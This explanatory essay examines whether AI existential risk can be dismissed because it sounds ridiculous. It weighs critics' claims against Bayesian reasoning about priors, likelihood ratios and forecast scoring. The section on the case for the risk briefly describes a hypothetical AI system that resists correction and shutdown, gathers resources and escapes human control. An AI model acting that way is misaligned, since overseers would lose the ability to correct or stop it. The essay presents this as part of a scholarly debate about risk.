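# Can AI existential risk be dismissed because it seems ridiculous?

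## The argument from ridiculousness and the terms needed to test it

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or permanently and drastically limits humanity's future. Some people who build AI systems take it seriously. Anthropic's chief executive was among those who signed a 2023 public statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", according to Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). Many other people reject the idea because it seems absurd to them, without examining the case for it. The argument from ridiculousness is their inference from "this claim seems ridiculous" to "this claim is very probably false".

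People seldom state the inference explicitly. An entry in *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online catalogue of reasons for doubt, comes close with the claim that AI risk is "fantastical and 'weird', and thus implausible".

### How people dismiss the risk

Nathan J. Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, made this argument at length in his 2022 article *Defective Altruism*. The article attacks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Robinson mocked people who leave poverty relief to work on "stopping Skynet from The Terminator", and wrote that a passage by the philosopher Toby Ord on why an intelligent system might resist being switched off read to him like "dystopian fiction". In *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reports that when the writer Garrison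 Lovely promoted a socialist case for caring about the far future, Robinson replied that AI risk sounded like science fiction. The blogger also says that Robinson has no other counterargument.

The last charge is unfair to the 2022 article. Robinson argues there that the physicists who thought an atomic bomb was feasible could explain how to build one, whereas the warnings about AI don't show that a superintelligent machine is possible. Whether or not it is correct, this objection doesn't depend on AI risk sounding like science fiction.

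At a press event in Paris in June 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor (2023) reported the remark and his reasons in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. LeCun argued that fear of a takeover projects human nature onto machines, and that an AI system will sit in a data centre with an off switch. If it turns out to be unsafe, he said, "you just don't build it". He compared the worry to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but not for many years. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the threat was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot.

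LeCun calls AI existential risk ridiculous as a conclusion, and a critic can examine his reasons for it. The argument from ridiculousness begins when people repeat the word without those reasons. Someone who reads only the headline learns that a Turing Award winner finds the idea laughable. His expert testimony should count for something, but LeCun shared that award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both voiced alarm.

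Critics still compare warnings about AI to fiction. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues what its title states. Lee Konstantinou's essay on Yudkowsky, online in the magazine Arc by October of that year, was subtitled "AI doomerism as fan fiction". A reviewer for The Listener called the book's warning hardly original, since science fiction has sounded it for more than a century. Academic criticism is cooler in tone and focuses more on motives. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) attributes AI researchers' bold predictions to vague core assumptions and opportunism. None of these remarks settles whether the prediction is true. As a reviewer wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, that is the only question that matters for a claim this large.

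### The case for the risk

The case for existential risk from AI begins with companies trying to build AI systems more capable than people at nearly everything. Such systems will probably pursue goals, because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable and because training may produce it even where nobody intends it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists these among the reasons to expect it. The remaining steps come from *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). It is hard to specify exactly what people want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Whatever its final goal, a system would do better at it by staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping its goal intact, so it would have reason to resist correction. If it were also far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking,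 perhaps after several rounds of improving itself, people might never regain control. The same paper describes a separate route, in which malicious people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Each step is open to dispute, and Grace wrote the case down in order to list the holes in it, but calling the case ridiculous doesn't identify a step that fails.

### The inference and the three conclusions people draw

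Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The claim that AI could destroy humanity seems ridiculous.
2. Claims that seem ridiculous are nearly always false.
3. Nothing else that is known about this claim makes it an exception.
4. Therefore the claim is very probably false.

Judging a claim by how often similar claims have been true is a respectable way to reason. Nearly every email from a stranger offering an inheritance is a fraud, so people are right to delete the next one unread. AI existential risk also does sound ridiculous to a great many people. The premise that most ridiculous-sounding claims are false is harder to assess, because the frequency depends on which past claims one counts. A set of past cases whose frequency serves as a starting estimate for a new one is called a *reference class*. Miracle cures and perpetual motion machines give one frequency, and dangers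 that researchers in the relevant field have warned about might give a rather different one. The argument also needs the premise that nothing else makes this claim an exception. People usually leave that premise unstated, but nobody can know it is true without examining the case for the risk.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that AI existential risk is improbable. People commonly also conclude that the risk is not worth their time and that society may ignore it, but both conclusions need further premises.

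Whether someone should spend time on a risk depends on what else they could be doing and whether they could make any difference. A nurse who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may reasonably go on nursing. Her decision doesn't imply that the risk is small, or that nobody else should work on it.

Society can ignore the risk only if nobody should be looking into it, which requires a much lower probability than merely "unlikely". Anders Sandberg, writing on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, compares two cases. If experts disagreed about whether a large asteroid would hit the Earth in the next century, most people would happily pay astronomers to find out, even if the chance looked low from the start. If someone proposed a study of the global risk from demon summoning, most people would refuse to spend anything. A person who thinks society can ignore AI existential risk has to consider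 it as unworthy of study as demon summoning, not just unlikely like the asteroid impact.

Robinson draws all three conclusions within a few paragraphs of his article. He treats the risk as a monster under the bed, calls working on it a bizarre use of one's time, and says the whole subject distracts from the real problems of computing. He also says he doesn't attach much importance to preventing human extinction ("Let the manatees have the planet, I say!"). If he means it, he could keep his conclusions about time and public attention even if an argument about probability persuaded him that the danger was real. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell combined two of the conclusions in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She called the claim "very unlikely and speculative" and then complained that it draws attention away from more important things.

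Society can also stop paying attention to a risk without anyone arguing that it should. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote "And then: we moved on" in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026), which describes how people went from open letters about extinction to using AI to plan birthday parties. Habit explains this change as well as any judgement about probability does.

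### Four kinds of silliness

The objection "that's silly" is hard to test partly because it can mean several things. Sandberg was writing after newspapers had covered a planned Cambridge project on existential risk with headlines about Terminators and killer robots. He describes a "silliness heuristic", by which people dismiss a message without thinking about it if it looks silly on the surface. He divides silliness into four kinds.

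- **Epistemic:** the claim is plainly wrong, offends common sense, has an extremely low probability to begin with, or lacks credible experts and evidence.
- **Practical:** the claim would change nothing for the listener, whether true or false.
- **Social:** the claim has links to low-status people or ideas, and taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish.
- **Political:** talking about the claim would harm the community, or it has few supporters, or it violates something people hold sacred.

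Only epistemic silliness bears directly on truth. To test whether a complaint is of this kind, we can suppose that the claim is true and ask whether the complaint would go away. A true claim can still be useless to the person who hears it, come from people with embarrassing opinions, or be politically hopeless. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That is a fair reason to trust his forecasts less, but the reviewer adds that one can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

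Social and political silliness can be indirect evidence about whether a view is true. Someone new to the subject has some reason to doubt a view if the people who hold it are usually wrong, or if informed people have examined it and declined to support it. The strength of that reason depends on those people's track records, and the embarrassment of sharing the view doesn't add to it.

In practice the kinds overlap. Sandberg notes that anything linked to a silly thing looks silly too. The *Taxonomy* entry mixes the kinds as well, mentioning both that AI risk seems weird and that people often place those who discuss it in "non-credible groups". Even the epistemic kind seldom involves much thought. According to Sandberg, people rarely estimate a claim's probability beyond noticing that it is unlike what they know (the absurdity heuristic), and they often bring up the lack of experts only to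 end the conversation.

### Five arguments inside one reaction

Academic writers have given the popular dismissals very little attention. Swoboda and colleagues found "hardly any scholarly publications" that develop the sceptical position rigorously, with a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one of the exceptions. The critics mostly publish in newspapers, blogs and interviews. Swoboda and colleagues therefore rebuilt three dismissals from the popular press, premise by premise:

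- Talk of extinction distracts from the harms that AI does now.
- AI is dangerous only in combination with human weaknesses, which people have reason to tackle anyway.
- Humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous system, the first being the decision whether to build it.

The paper argues that all three arguments fall short. The checkpoint argument is essentially LeCun's, and it is the only one mainly about whether a catastrophe will happen; the other two are about where to put money and attention. The paper responds that people may not recognise a dangerous system before they build it, and that competitors may not agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. A sceptic might note that one of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published that letter, but readers can check the objections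 without trusting him.

Swoboda and colleagues' list does not include ridiculousness. They say they chose the arguments they believed to be the most popular, but they don't report a count. The LessWrong post *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* describes "it is ridiculous" or "it is sci-fi" as the most common objection outside specialist circles, though this is its author's impression and is also not based on a count. The author also suspects that people reach an extremely low probability of disaster only through this argument, since the technical objections mostly support being less sure.

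The post is an attempt to build the best case for the reaction. It features Bob, a sceptic, and Alice, who is worried, and it splits Bob's gut feeling into five arguments:

- **The long trend.** The total value of what humans consume has risen for about 12,000 years, and an existential catastrophe would break the trend.
- **Clever arguments fail.** Good theories have often turned out wrong in ways nobody expected, so Alice's may too.
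- **Science fiction as a filter.** A bad idea is unlikely to reach Bob unless it makes a good story, so among the ideas he has heard of, those from science fiction tend to be worse.
- **Alice's interest.** Alice gains donations or standing if Bob believes her, so he should partly discount what she tells him.
- **Too much time online.** Most discussion of the risk happens on the internet, which leans towards bad news.

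Of these arguments, Bob depends most on the long trend. He grants that most possible futures contain no humans, and the trend is his only reason to expect a better outcome. Without it, showing that Alice's theory is wrong would no longer show that humanity is safe. The point about the internet is by far the least developed, with only a single sentence.

The author calls the combined argument "extremely strong" but still finds the case for the risk "stronger or at least balanced" against it. In a reply in the comments, evidently the same person estimates the chance of catastrophe at something like 99% if Yudkowsky's picture of AI is right, and at about 60% after allowing for the ways theories go wrong. The author acknowledges that these are guesses. But even after setting out to give the sceptic's gut feeling its due, the author arrived at a probability that no sceptic would accept.

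### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Sorting out who is right about the size of that discount requires a way to combine a first impression with later evidence. Bayes' rule provides one. It needs two quantities. The *prior probability* is the probability that a person gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

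posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone finds a claim so ridiculous that they give it a prior probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. They then see evidence that is 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 50 to 999, which is a probability of 50/1,049, or about 4.8%.

Suppose 100,000 claims sound equally ridiculous, and 100 of them are true. A certain kind of evidence turns up for half of the true claims and 1% of the false ones, so it is 50 times as likely to turn up for a true claim as for a false one. That leaves 50 true claims and 999 false ones with such evidence. Most of the claims with good evidence are still false, because there were so many false claims to begin with.

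The sceptic in this example was right to start with a low probability and is still right to think the claim probably false. But a chance of nearly one in twenty that humanity comes to a permanent bad end is far higher than the chance of disaster from demon summoning, so it no longer follows that society may ignore the risk.

The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and people disagree enormously about what ratio the real arguments deserve. Either side can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a claim gets a prior of 0.1% because it is strange, its strangeness can't be used again later as new evidence against it. Similarly, ten experts who all got their worry from the same book don't provide ten independent ratios to multiply together.

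The rule also implies that "it sounds like science fiction" is evidence against a claim only if false claims sound that way more often than true ones. Bentham's Bulldog replies to Robinson that any prediction about the future will sound like science fiction. If true and false predictions sound that way equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

In the survey Taylor reported of 119 chief executives at a Yale event in 2023, 58% said that AI could never destroy humanity. Taken literally, "never" means a probability of zero, and no evidence could change these executives' view because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A prior of one in a million can rise, but the same evidence that raised 0.1% to 4.8% would raise it only to about one in 20,000. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether a feeling of ridiculousness can justify a prior of one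 in a million, or only one in a thousand.

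## How the feeling of absurdity works and when it misleads

Whether a feeling of absurdity can justify a prior of one in a thousand, or one in a million, depends on what causes the feeling and how often it is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed both questions in a blog post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). He has an obvious interest in showing that people dismiss strange ideas too quickly, but readers can check much of his account against evidence gathered by others.

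### Absurdity as a lack of resemblance

Yudkowsky starts from the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what they expect. A year earlier, he had described a famous demonstration of it in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 88 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked them to rank statements about her by probability. Of the students, 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Linda's description resembled a feminist, and the resemblance made the first statement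 feel likely without any calculation.

Yudkowsky describes the absurdity heuristic as the reverse of the representativeness heuristic. The less an outcome resembles what a situation normally produces, the less likely it seems, and at the extreme it seems absurd. His examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and "machines thinking". He offers this as a guess about psychology and leaves open whether the brain has a separate mechanism for detecting absurdity.

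The *absurdity heuristic* usually works. Eggs don't unscramble themselves, and investigating every report that one had would leave little time for anything else. LessWrong's wiki entry on the heuristic describes it as "normally very useful".

Experiments with children give the resemblance account some support. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, asked 159 children aged four to seven about unusual events, such as someone owning a pet peacock or eating pickle-flavoured ice cream. They asked some children whether someone could do these things and others whether someone ever had. Both groups mostly said no, so the children weren't just misunderstanding the word "could". In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, children were more willing to accept an improbable event after hearing about a similar one. Psychologists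 haven't settled whether children search their memory for similar cases or try to picture how the event could come about. Adults readily accept that someone could own a pet peacock, and the adult errors the paper mentions concern immoral actions, which people sometimes call impossible when they have to answer quickly. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about how adults respond to the claim that AI might cause human extinction.

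If the account is roughly right, the feeling depends on the listener's past experience as well as on the claim. In a 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky cites research finding that people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. He suggests that people may underestimate extinction risks for the same reason, since nobody has experienced an extinction. An AI catastrophe would therefore feel absurd to most people even if it were likely. But an alien invasion would feel absurd too, so past experience explains why a real danger might seem ridiculous without helping anyone tell real dangers from imaginary ones.

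Yudkowsky also suspects that the feeling of absurdity is stronger when a claim would ruin a plan or suggests a swindle. A man's report of a little blue man in the street is merely odd, but if he promises that a little blue man will bring you a pot of gold in exchange for your wallet, you become suspicious. Yudkowsky was thinking of how fiercely people reject projections of future technology. He has no data on this, but it might explain why people scorn a warning about AI more when it comes with an appeal for money.

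### When the heuristic fails

Yudkowsky names three circumstances in which the absurdity heuristic becomes a bias. They fit AI unevenly.

**Known laws contradict appearances.** A rising helium balloon looks absurd because almost everything else falls when released. Anyone who can calculate how fast the balloon should rise ought to trust the calculation over the appearance. Yudkowsky's historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whose accusers in 1913 called his claims about transmitting speech across the Atlantic "absurd".

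Nobody has a calculation of this kind for an AI catastrophe. Human brains plan, persuade and invent, so physics permits objects that do these things, and thinking machines are not absurd in principle. That doesn't show that engineers can build something far more capable than a brain, which was part of Robinson's complaint, or that such a machine would be dangerous. The argument that nearly any goal gives a system reason to avoid being switched off is fairly general, but its premises are much easier to dispute than the physics of balloons.

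Even relying on physical laws takes some care. Yudkowsky claims that no event of the 20th century violated the conservation of energy as people knew it in 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions did violate the 1850 version, and that physicists now preserve the law by treating mass as a form of energy.

**People ignore abstract evidence.** Evidence can outweigh a first impression even when it is much less certain than a law of nature. Yudkowsky believes studies show that marginal spending on medicine has no net effect, and he would call it absurdity bias to reject those studies merely because it seems obvious that medicine cures people. The example is a little awkward, because someone might also reject the finding after reading the studies and doubting their methods.

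The same distinction matters for AI. Someone who has worked through the case Grace set out and thinks one of its steps fails has considered the abstract evidence and found it weak, while someone who stopped at the word "Terminator" hasn't considered it. One commenter suggested that people trust the feeling of absurdity because it seems direct and reliable, whereas abstract reasoning seems prone to error and overconfidence. That is a sensible reason to discount a long argument, but people can't know how much to discount it until they have looked at it.

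The heuristic also fails when familiar surface regularities change during the period a forecast covers. Yudkowsky claims that over fifty-year intervals, the future is usually absurd by present standards. A commenter objected that he had skipped the interesting question of which regularities are stable and for how long.

Some features of the world evidently stay stable enough for knowledgeable people to forecast them decades ahead, so it is too sweeping to say that the future is absurd. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring forecasts, studied such features with Karvetski and other colleagues in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They examined forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose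 these subjects because they change slowly, by less than 25% over 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. The researchers acknowledge that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think.

AI's capabilities have been much less stable. A 2022 tournament collected forecasts from domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with accurate records in earlier tournaments). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and domain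 experts gave them 24.6%.

Unstable regularities are therefore the best reason to distrust a feeling of absurdity about AI. But "machines can't do that" and "humanity survives and stays in charge" are different regularities, and the repeated failure of the first doesn't show that the second is about to fail. Forecasters also sometimes expect too much change. In the same tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. If the feeling of absurdity is a poor guide to what AI will do, sceptics have one less reason for confidence, but that isn't in itself a reason for alarm.

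### Does "absurd" do worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky also claims that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy", and that people would have been better off saying "I don't know". Maximum entropy here means spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, so a claim that is either true or false gets 50%.

To test this, we need a way to score forecasts. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty in bits is:

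penalty = −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

Someone who says 50% always pays exactly 1 bit. Someone who says that a claim has a 1% chance pays only 0.0145 bits if it turns out false, but 6.64 bits if it turns out true. Let *f* be the share of supposedly absurd claims that come true. The 1% forecaster does as badly as the 50% forecaster when

6.64*f* + 0.0145(1 − *f*) = 1

which gives *f* ≈ 0.149. Calling claims absurd, in the sense of 1% likely, is therefore worse than saying "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of those claims come true. Yudkowsky did not publish a calculation like this; the break-even figures below are original arithmetic from the formula.

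| What "absurd" means | Penalty if the claim is false (bits) | Penalty if the claim is true (bits) | Share that must come true for 50% to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.152 | 3.32 | about 27% |
| 1% | 0.0145 | 6.64 | about 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 9.97 | about 10% |
| One in a million | almost 0 | 19.93 | about 5% |

The more extreme a forecaster's probabilities are, the fewer surprises it takes for them to score worse than uninformed guesses. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, which no number of correct forecasts can offset.

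Yudkowsky doesn't count how often supposedly absurd claims have come true, but research on expert forecasters gives some idea of how often confident people are wrong. Leonard Mlodinow's New York Times review of *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) discusses Tetlock's earlier study of 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. About 15% of the events to which the experts gave little or no chance happened. If "little or no chance" meant 1%, the experts were right at the break-even point. If some of them meant 5% or 10%, they did better. Overall, according to the online summary *Expert Political judgment*, the experts barely beat a rule of giving 33% to each of three possible outcomes.

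In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found a similar failure rate across 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. The forecasters were well calibrated overall, with an average confidence of 65.4% and an accuracy of 63.3%. But forecasts made with absolute certainty came true only 84% of the time, so outcomes that forecasters had ruled out happened in about 16% of cases. Even if we count those forecasts as 99% rather than 100%, a forecast of 50% would have earned a slightly better logarithmic score.

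Neither study comes close to proving Yudkowsky's claim, because the questions weren't about absurd things. The intelligence agency that sponsored the competition chose hard questions and avoided events it thought had a chance below 10% or above 90%. The results show that people are too ready to express near-certainty about difficult questions. Whether AI could destroy humanity is one of those questions only if the case for it has some merit.

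A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the more basic objection that the absurdities people remember are a selected sample. If we look only at things that seemed absurd a century ago and then happened, the absurdity heuristic fails by construction. Few people remember the absurd predictions that stayed absurd. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 absurd-sounding claims come true. Someone who assigns each claim a 1% probability gets a total log-score penalty of about 81 bits, while someone who says "I don't know" and assigns each 50% gets 1,000 bits.

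The commenter also recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had come true or nearly so. This is weaker evidence because the people who made them presumably didn't find them absurd.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with an example. Suppose "absurd" means a 1% probability, but one in ten of the claims people call absurd is true. For that claim, 1% is ten times too low compared with 10%, and this outweighs the small gain in accuracy on the other nine. The arithmetic supports this, since over ten such claims a forecaster who says 1% gets a total penalty of 6.8 bits, while one who says 10% gets 4.7. But a forecaster who says "I don't know", or 50%, gets 10 bits. Calling claims absurd can therefore be much worse than giving an honest low probability, but still better than claiming total ignorance.

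So Yudkowsky hasn't shown that calling claims absurd did worse than maximum entropy. He would need evidence that about 5% to 15% of all the claims people called absurd came true, depending on how strongly they meant the word. A rate that high seems unlikely across all such claims, though it could hold for a narrower group, such as researchers' forecasts about their own technology.

### Two senses of "absurd"

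The commenter who raised the problem of selection later traced much of the disagreement to two meanings of "absurd". The word can mean *surface-implausible* (the claim sounds wrong before anyone examines it) or *almost certainly false*, with a probability below 1% or 0.1%. The commenter thought surface implausibility was some evidence against a claim, and that Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant it was no evidence at all, but agreed with him that it can never justify near-certainty about the distant future on its own.

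The argument from ridiculousness depends on moving from "this sounds absurd" to "this is almost certainly false". Suppose someone would give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance before considering how strange it sounds. If false forecasts sound absurd three times as often as true ones, the strangeness should lower that to about 3.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, false forecasts would have to sound absurd 111 times as often as true ones. Even if every false forecast sounded absurd, fewer than one in a hundred true forecasts could sound absurd. That ratio is hard to believe for long-range forecasts of technology, although it may well be right for reports of little blue men.

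Another commenter preferred to reserve "absurd" for claims that contradict an organising principle of a whole system of thought. Such a claim can still be true, and if so it matters a great deal. He recommended going through any supporting evidence slowly and explicitly, because the urge to dismiss it will be strong. AI existential risk is arguably absurd in this sense, since it conflicts with the assumption that people control their tools.

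### Every argument stops somewhere

Sceptics can reply that everyone relies on the feeling of absurdity, including people who worry about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument after mocking Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader worried that he had offered little besides ridicule. The complaint had some force because Alexander takes AI risk seriously and knows that many people find it absurd.

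*Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022) argues that every argument eventually rests on dismissing some possibility as absurd. Someone who calculates that Saudi Arabia's Neom project would cost ten times its budget is assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. Research on Saudi construction costs could support that assumption, but only by assuming that there is no secret Saudi programme to develop and hide amazing building technology. Any argument against the secret programme would have assumptions of its own. It is closed-minded to question no assumptions, but nobody can finish questioning all of them, so everyone has to trust their intuition at some point.

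Alexander thinks a writer arguing in public can stop at the first level where the audience agrees. For example, hardly any of his readers thought Neom was a good idea, so he didn't need to argue the point further. He objects when people claim to settle a question that has supporters on both sides and then just call one side absurd. When he was young, he looked for rebuttals of a book on extrasensory perception and found only sceptics laughing at it, so he learned nothing about what was wrong with its studies. By this standard, "that's absurd" isn't an adequate public reply to warnings about AI, since well-informed people disagree about them.

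Private thought is harder. Alexander complains that Yudkowsky's three circumstances help only when someone else hands over clear facts "on a silver platter". They don't tell a person thinking alone whether to keep looking. He suggests four partial remedies, which he calls parts of "a mediocre answer":

- Make predictions and keep score. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are giving up on ideas too soon.
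- Reconsider when someone you trust asks you to and brings facts.
- Occasionally check something you are sure of, in case everyone else is sure of it for no good reason.
- Ask why the idea came to your attention. You can dismiss the thought that a random number up to a million will be 282,058, because you had no reason to think of that number. Neom deserves more scrutiny because a government says it is possible, though Alexander explains this away by the king's megalomania and people's fear of voicing dissent.

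He admits that explaining away a belief by its holders' motives is a kind of argument that he hates and that always fails.

Checking forecasts against outcomes improves people's judgment only up to a point. Moore and colleagues found that an hour of training halved forecasters' overconfidence over the following year, but the most confident forecasts remained unreliable in both trained and untrained groups. Forecasters also can't practise on human extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of existential risk. People can learn from their record that they say "1%" too readily, but not what probability to assign to existential risk from AI.

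Some of the people who build AI warn that it poses an existential risk, so the idea isn't arbitrary, like a number picked at random. A sceptic who asks where the idea came from has to account for these warnings. The sceptic can attribute them to hype or self-interest, but that is a claim about particular people, and it needs evidence.

Alexander's regress defends sceptics against the charge that they are irrational merely because they stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that they have stopped in the right place. His example of someone who stops wrongly is a man who says that monkeys can't turn into humans and that he needn't think about evolution any further. The regress also doesn't favour sceptics over worriers, who may find it just as absurd that rival companies would all agree to stop building a dangerous system.

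LeCun's argument rests on the premise that engineers won't build an AI system that turns out to be unsafe, which other people can dispute by looking at how companies behave. Someone who says only "that's science fiction" hasn't offered a premise about AI that anyone could check. They may have good reason to stop there, since nobody can investigate everything, but a lack of time isn't evidence about how probable the catastrophe is.

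## Ridiculousness stated as a low prior probability

People who call AI existential risk absurd may be relying on a reasonable premise that they never state. Holden Karnofsky tried to work out what it might be in *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021. He had an interest in answering the objection because he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, although he says it was his own first reaction too. *Transformative AI* means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He was thinking especially of AI that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology.

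### What "too wild" means

Karnofsky suggests that when a claim seems too wild to be likely, there is usually a simple, relevant view on which it is very unlikely, whatever the detailed arguments for it. If a founder says that their start-up will be the next Google, the simple view is that there are perhaps millions of start-ups and hardly any end up like Google, even among those whose founders were sure they would. If someone says that college will be obsolete in ten years, the simple view is that it has been far from obsolete for hundreds of years. The simple view sets a low prior probability, and the founder has to explain what makes this start-up different.

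Stating the objection as a low prior improves on "that's science fiction" because the sceptic has to name the simple view, and both sides can then ask what prior it supports and how much evidence would overcome it.

Karnofsky lists several simple views that might lie behind the reaction to AI. One is that hardly any century can be the most important one, and another is that researchers have tried and failed for decades to build AI of this kind. Others are that economies don't change that fast, that enthusiasts have hyped AI before, and that most people who say their cause is hugely important must be wrong. He accepts that some people may also have an intuition they can't break down any further. The arguments about centuries and failed attempts are the easiest to test because they yield numbers.

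### Extraordinary claims in terms of odds

The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" expresses much the same idea. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen relied on a version of it when he discussed AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what Fridman's guests said about AI into premises and conclusions. Their reconstruction of Andreessen's argument runs roughly like this:

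1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
2. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
3. The arguments for it are unfalsifiable.
4. The people who make them also contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI system capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.
5. Therefore the arguments are unfounded speculation.

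The wording comes from the models, not from Andreessen. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments from the podcast and had no reservations about 196 of them, so the method seems fairly reliable. The models marked premise 2 as implicit, meaning they added it because the argument needs it.

Koçak and colleagues then compared Andreessen's reasoning with Yudkowsky's. They concluded that the two disagree about how extraordinary the claim is because they disagree about whether Yudkowsky's story of an AI system escaping human control makes sense. If that is right, Andreessen finds the claim extraordinary because he thinks the story is incoherent, and changing his mind about the story would also lower the standard of proof. Premise 2 would then add little of its own. Most of the debate on the podcast seems to follow this pattern. Koçak and colleagues attribute about two-thirds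 of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect.

In terms of odds, an extraordinary claim is one with low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence that a claim needs:

required likelihood ratio = target odds ÷ prior odds

How much evidence a claim needs therefore depends on the probability it has to reach as well as on the prior. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs a likelihood ratio of 999 before the claim is as likely as not, but a ratio of only about 10 before it reaches 1%. Andreessen's slogan doesn't include a target probability. A sceptic who asks for enough evidence to *believe* in a catastrophe is asking for a likelihood ratio about a hundred times larger than the one needed to reach a 1% chance.

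Evidence also needn't look impressive to have a high likelihood ratio. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) gives the example of a shuffled pack of cards. The pack has about 10^68 possible orders, so the prior probability of any particular order is tiny. Yet if someone deals the cards face up, one look is enough to be confident of the order, because you would almost never seem to see that order if the cards were in a different one.

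### One century out of thousands

In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it did, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happened, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives about 33% for the loss of human control and 17% for the whole sequence. Karnofsky puts the chance that ours is the "most important century" at 15% to 30%, depending on which of these outcomes would make it so.

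The objection is that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one, because there are so many. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on what counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If our future is about as long as our past, the total is 1,000 to 100,000 centuries. Only one of them can be the most important, so the prior probability that it is ours is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky points out that his own view lowers this prior further, because a civilisation that lasts for billions of years contains tens of millions of centuries.

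The table gives the likelihood ratio needed to get from each prior to a chosen probability.

| Prior | To reach 1% | To reach 15% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 176 | 999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,010 | about 17,600 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 101,000 | about 1.8 million | about 10 million |

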